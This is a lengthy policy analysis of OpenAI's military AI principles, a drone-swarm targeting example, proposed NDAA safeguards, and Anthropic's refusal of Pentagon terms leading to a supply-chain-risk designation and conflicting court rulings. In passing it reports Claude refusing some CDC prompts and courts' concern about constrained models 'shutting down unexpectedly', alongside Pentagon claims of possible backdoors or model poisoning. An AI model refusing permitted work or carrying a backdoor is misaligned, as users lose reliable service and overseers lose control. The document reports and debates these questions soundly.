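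| Text | Could an OpenAI model pick the launchers? |
|---|---|
| February red line | No |
| February contract clause | Probably, unless law or policy requires human control of this weapon |
| July principles | Probably, after heightened scrutiny, if the commander's decisions are informed and operators can manage the swarm |
| ARI's proposed rule | No, because a person must approve each target |

The commander has limited the target type, area and duration, which are almost exactly the limits OpenAI lists. But the commander may not have made an informed decision. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests of the Pentagon's Maven system, the software correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow, while human analysts did so 84 per cent of the time. These figures come from early versions of Maven, not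 from any OpenAI model, but they show why a commander who knows only a system's average accuracy may not know enough to approve a mission in bad weather.

A supervisor with a stop button might help, but only if they had time to use it. If the swarm attacked 50 targets in ten minutes, the supervisor would have an average of 12 seconds for each. OpenAI's principles address this problem by requiring judgment that is "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and warn that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the capacity to check it. They do not set a minimum time or a maximum error rate, so two reviewers could apply them in good faith and disagree about whether this swarm meets them.

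A model in a data centre might also have a smaller role, such as turning the commander's order into search areas while other software on the drones picks the launchers. It would then be harder to say that OpenAI's model "directs" the weapon. The July text handles this case better because its criteria include how close a system is to the use of force and what part it plays in targeting. However, the principles do not mention cloud-only deployment, which OpenAI had presented in February as one of its main safeguards against autonomous weapons.

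### The arms-race objection

Critics of the second premise argue that the policy creates part of the danger it is meant to counter. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. The United States adopts military AI to deter China. Chinese planners cannot be sure of this purpose, so they prepare for the worst and speed up their own military AI programs. American officials then cite those programs as a reason to go faster. AI makes the problem worse than it was with missiles, because a satellite can count launchers but cannot inspect their software or see how much human control it allows.

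The Intercept's 2025 critique of OpenAI, "Whose National Security?", contrasted the company's founding promise to benefit all people with its later pitch to Washington for AI that would keep America ahead of China. Heidy Khlaaf has charged that AI laboratories profit from the story of a race with China. They clearly do, since a government that believes it is in a race buys more and regulates less. That is a reason to want evidence from people who are not selling AI, but it does not show that the rivalry is invented.

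There is some evidence that the Chinese military is interested in the same kind of models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's openly released Llama model for military use. This supports OpenAI's first premise as far as research goes, but does not establish that China has fielded such a system. It also complicates the idea of two separate camps, since the researchers started from an American model.

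Defenders reply that restraint by one side does not stop the other. The 2021 commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons largely for this reason. It doubted that Russia or China would comply with one, and noted that states had no reliable way to verify compliance. This is a strong argument against abstaining alone, but it does not show that every limit is futile. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents both affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, although neither country can easily verify the other's conduct.

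The reply is weakest on testing. A country gains little by fielding an unreliable weapon first, whatever its rival does, and there are signs that the US is already weakening its checks in its haste. In a June memorandum, President Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. The US military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, ten times what it could process before Maven.

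During that campaign a missile hit a school in Minab and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, the technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that officials had failed to update a database and that others had built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. If Baker is right, more time for checking might have saved the school, but a better model would not have.

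### Who sets the limits?

Altman reminded staff that operational decisions were not theirs to make, and the principle is sound. Voters can remove a government but not OpenAI's board, and a company that could veto individual operations would hold a kind of power that the Charter warns against. A Pentagon official likewise told NOTUS that responsibility lies with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting its obligations.

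Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, thinks this leaves out the developers. The more autonomous a system is, she told Small Wars Journal, "the more the decisions that developers make ultimately drive outcomes". In the swarm example, the commander decides once, and the software's developers have in effect decided what counts as a launcher.

Deference to government also works only as well as the oversight of that government. ARI points out that the Pentagon has never defined the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that its own directive requires. Just Security reports that the Trump administration has significantly cut resources for assessing civilian harm. OpenAI answers this objection in principle by deferring only to governments that are accountable and act within the rule of law. But under the principles, OpenAI itself judges whether a government meets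 that condition, and it earns money from the contract.

It is also uncertain whether OpenAI could act on such a judgment. The company says that sustained misalignment may lead it to narrow, suspend or end a partnership. But the June memorandum stops suppliers from withdrawing deployed models on their own, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web. Small Wars Journal reports that it also directs agencies to terminate contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policy, with waivers of at most a year. A supplier that firmly enforced its principles could therefore be excluded from future deployments while still being unable to withdraw from a current one.

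OpenAI's main practical response is to strengthen oversight bodies. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, published by OpenAI on 18 August 2026, promises them $5 million in training, technical support and credits for OpenAI products over the next year. OpenAI will also work with them on trial tools for examining the records behind an AI-assisted decision, including the model's inputs, outputs and use of other software. Where feasible, the tools will work with other companies' models. The oversight bodies will control the evidence and findings, which only authorised officials may see. OpenAI says that it does not oversee the government and should not.

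In the swarm case, such records would let an inspector check what the commander knew and why the software chose each target. One company would supply both the system under review and some of the tools for reviewing it, which is awkward, though leaving control with the institutions reduces the conflict of interest. The larger limitation is that the initiative treats weak oversight as a shortage of skills and software. It cannot give an inspector legal access to a classified programme or replace staff the government has cut.

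### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

In July, OpenAI also said it supported legislative efforts to set safeguards for some of the highest-risk military uses of AI, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it did not endorse a particular bill in the announcement. The main candidate is the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets Pentagon policy.

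The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on 10 June. Much of its text on AI comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill they introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026) would have the Pentagon categorise each system by the level of human judgment needed to reduce risks to life, and keep a means of deactivating systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. As Liang describes it, the committee's version requires that autonomous weapons and military AI:

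- let human operators supervise, intervene and take manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how the system selected targets
- work as expected in realistic tests against adversaries who adapt
- comply with international law and the rules of engagement.

It would also create a database of failures and near misses, and prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, though not from helping to target one. The text bans using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), but Liang finds its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI.

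The House version directs the Pentagon to update its own policies and consider many of the same issues, but defers more to officials. ARI's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* criticises the House draft for failing to strengthen human control.

A provision from Senator Mark Kelly in the Senate text would, if enacted, effectively override any attempt to remove human involvement when the Pentagon rewrites its autonomous-weapons directive. Neither Hegseth nor OpenAI could then change the minimum standard alone. But the bill would probably still allow the drone swarm if operators could supervise and stop it. Just Security found that none of the Senate proposals fully defined meaningful human control or settled how much time and information an operator needs. A separate bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin has a more measurable test, under which an AI system used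 for force could not have a higher error rate than trained human operators.

The bill's difficulties in Congress have had little to do with AI. On 14 July the Senate fell short of the 60 votes needed to take up its version, voting 50–46, and on 22 July the House passed its own by 216–212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) reports that most Democrats opposed the legislation because of the Iran war. The House also attached a contentious bill on voter identification. Ruebner's *Congress Might Sneakily Use Lame Duck* (2026), an opinion piece about the bill's provisions on Israel, says that by 13 November the two armed services committees were informally negotiating a final text.

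As of early December 2026, the bill appears not to have become law, and it is unclear which of its AI provisions will survive. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. The next Congress would then have to take up the legislation, with both chambers controlled by Democrats, who wrote most of the Senate proposals.

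## What Google, Meta, Anthropic and others did

Most of OpenAI's competitors made much the same choice about military work. Google and Meta dropped restrictions on military use within about a year of OpenAI's January 2024 rewrite of its usage policy, and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms a few days before OpenAI did. Anthropic also supplied the military, but it refused to give up two limits on the use of its models, and the government tried to exclude it from federal work.

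| Company | Earlier restriction | What changed | Limits that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2018 pledge against weapons and some surveillance | Removed the pledge in February 2025 | General commitments to human oversight, international law and human rights |
| Meta | Llama's usage policy banned military use | Exempted US defence users in November 2024 | The ban still covers users without an exemption |
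| xAI | No comparable public pledge | Agreed to classified use in February 2026 | Contract terms not public |
| Anthropic | Usage policy with several limits on government use | Offered to drop most of them in the talks of 2025–26 | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare |

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google had made the best-known promise. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its Maven contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included technologies meant "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", in the wording The Intercept quotes, and surveillance that violated international norms. But Google said at the time that it would keep working with the armed forces on matters such as cybersecurity, training,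 and search and rescue.

In February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI uses it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead, which was also OpenAI's argument. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it does not rule out any category of use. Google explained itself more openly than OpenAI had in January 2024, but OpenAI could say that it had changed only its rules for customers, while Google had withdrawn a statement about its own conduct.

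Google won one of the four Pentagon contracts of July 2025. The contract called for the company to brief officials on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" and run seminars on responsible AI, according to documents The Intercept obtained. Google later agreed to supply its AI to classified networks as well.

Meta's position differed because anyone can download its Llama models and run them on their own machines. Llama's usage policy banned military and espionage uses. In November 2024, days after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had adapted Llama, Meta exempted US defence and national-security agencies and their contractors. It argued that the United States would gain if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world standard. Meta later extended the exemption to allied governments, and in 2025 it began developing headsets for soldiers with Anduril.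 The Chinese researchers had ignored the ban, and Meta had no technical means of stopping them. Meta also cannot monitor a model or take it back once an approved military customer has downloaded it, whereas OpenAI keeps some control by running its models in the cloud.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seems to have had no comparable pledge to give up. It announced a government version of its Grok model after winning its own contract in July 2025. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that an update had recently led Grok to produce racist and antisemitic comments and to call itself "MechaHitler". The Pentagon went ahead anyway, and on 23 February 2026 Axios reported a deal to use Grok in classified systems. A week later a Pentagon official would cite "hidden biases" in Claude among the reasons for excluding Anthropic.

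### Anthropic as a military supplier

In November 2024 Anthropic joined Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. The Pentagon had begun using Claude in military operations that year, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of this work. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national-security customers, since March 2025. The usage policy for Pentagon work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.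 Both prohibitions were in force when the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and when it then awarded the company its July 2025 contract.

US Central Command used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", according to a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. Hegseth had already ordered the Pentagon to phase Claude out. Central Command's use of Claude probably did not break Anthropic's rules, which forbid autonomous attacks but not target lists that an officer approves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren on the war's first day.

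The district court found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could enforce its two prohibitions only as contract terms. Claude Gov included a monitoring tool that gave each prompt a risk score, but the tool could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores. OpenAI's claim to have more guardrails than Anthropic therefore seems more plausible than it did in February, at least for technical guardrails, although Anthropic's contractual limits were firmer.

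### The dispute over two prohibitions

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove all but two.

On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. On autonomous weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. This argument is narrower than an ethical objection to such weapons, and it could eventually stop applying as models improve. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

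The Pentagon's main objection was to Anthropic deciding how the military could use its technology. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with both companies, wrote that by setting terms stricter than the law, Anthropic was giving itself an "operational veto". He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, it is the strongest point in the Pentagon's favour, because an officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more generally that a supplier able to withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk, even if it has no intention of sabotage.

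Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive had raised the question with a software contractor, and Anthropic did not try to stop the use. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

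On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

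### The supply-chain risk designation

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The following week he issued formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

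| Measure | Outcome in court |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Blocked by the district court |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Struck down by the district court |
| Designation under the 2010 defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Struck down by the district court |
| Designation under the 2018 supply-chain security law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit |

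Lin ruled on 27 August. The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The district court interpreted it as covering covert acts and hacking, and saw no connection with a company that openly argues over contract terms. The evidence of any danger was also thin. In a four-page memo, Michael had warned of backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during an operation, but nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only remaining basis for its argument was its distrust of the company.

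Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She relied partly on the timing of an email about a new contract that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth finalised the designation. Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for its decision. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court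 upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

Lin had viewed one such refusal differently. In 2025 Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the company had acted maliciously or even carelessly.

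### How both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on different measures under different laws. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information system, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Congress also required challenges under that law to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Lin could not review the second designation. The appeals court was not reviewing Trump's order or Hegseth's ban on contractors. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. The rest of the government does not have to do the same, and a defence contractor may use Claude for its other business.

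The two courts' constitutional reasoning is much harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements had provoked the government. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, and that the company had a fair chance to contest the decision after receiving notice. The courts were judging separate designations, but both were made within the same few days and arose from the same dispute.

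The majority's reasoning could also matter to OpenAI. OpenAI says it can update its classifiers, which puts them closer to the danger the majority described than Claude Gov, which Anthropic could not change after delivery. OpenAI is in a safer legal position mainly because it has an agreement that the Pentagon accepts. The government's argument about opacity applies to every company's models. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers at a July hearing called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like physical hardware.

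On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed Lin's earlier, temporary order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

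Contractors may avoid Anthropic even where the law lets them use it. During the California case, the Justice Department said the designation at issue would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. But after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

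### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026, while both cases were under way, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Meta was not among them. The Pentagon said the agreements allowed "lawful operational use" and would keep it from depending on a single supplier. It did not publish the contracts.

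In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements and for any limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons (Warren, 2026). She asked whether the terms were identical, and whether OpenAI's had changed since 28 February. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model, and whether officials had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. Another question was whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies terms or narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic in February, and the answer to that might be the most revealing. She set a deadline of 20 July.

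### Does one company's refusal matter?

People who support supplying the Pentagon can defend OpenAI's decision by arguing that refusing is pointless, because a rival will take the work. Critics can argue that each company that accepts makes it harder for the others to refuse, and that OpenAI is therefore partly responsible for Anthropic's position. Both arguments assume that the Pentagon can easily replace one supplier with another.

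Google's withdrawal from Maven delayed the company's own involvement in military work but did not stop the military from using AI to find targets. The programme continued without Google, and Claude reportedly proposed targets in Iran through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Eight years after the protests, Google was itself supplying classified networks.

In 2026 OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, but replacing Claude took longer. Central Command kept using it in the Iran campaign, and the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove it. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence. According to news reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos. The government evidently did not regard all frontier models as interchangeable,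 and a company with a better model can refuse more demands than one with an average model.

Anthropic's refusal also affected the terms on which OpenAI stepped in. Without it, OpenAI would have had much less reason to go back to Michael for the 2 March amendment. So the claim that refusing changes nothing is too strong, although the refusal did not keep frontier AI out of the war.

Direct evidence supports the second claim. Hegseth mentioned his other vendors to Amodei in person the day after news of the xAI deal. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. But Anthropic had not given in by the September ruling, and Michael's email suggests that it still had bargaining power five days after OpenAI signed. The designation probably did more than competition to weaken other suppliers. Losing a contract means losing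 one customer, whereas Anthropic told the district court that the measures, if they took full effect, would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients and cut its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Trade associations said their members feared the same treatment.

OpenAI tried to limit the damage to Anthropic. When it announced its agreement, it said that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But OpenAI had already agreed to the deal when it made these requests public, so it had little leverage, and Hegseth issued the formal designations a few days later. Some OpenAI employees joined Google staff, in a personal capacity, in a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit.

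Equal terms might not have ended the dispute. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, and he had spent months seeking limits beyond existing law. Equal terms could still have helped the other suppliers by giving them a minimum that the Pentagon had already accepted. The documents released so far do not show whether Google or xAI received OpenAI's language on surveillance and weapons. If they did not, the Pentagon has suppliers on its classified networks with fewer limits than OpenAI, and it can point to them when it next negotiates with OpenAI.
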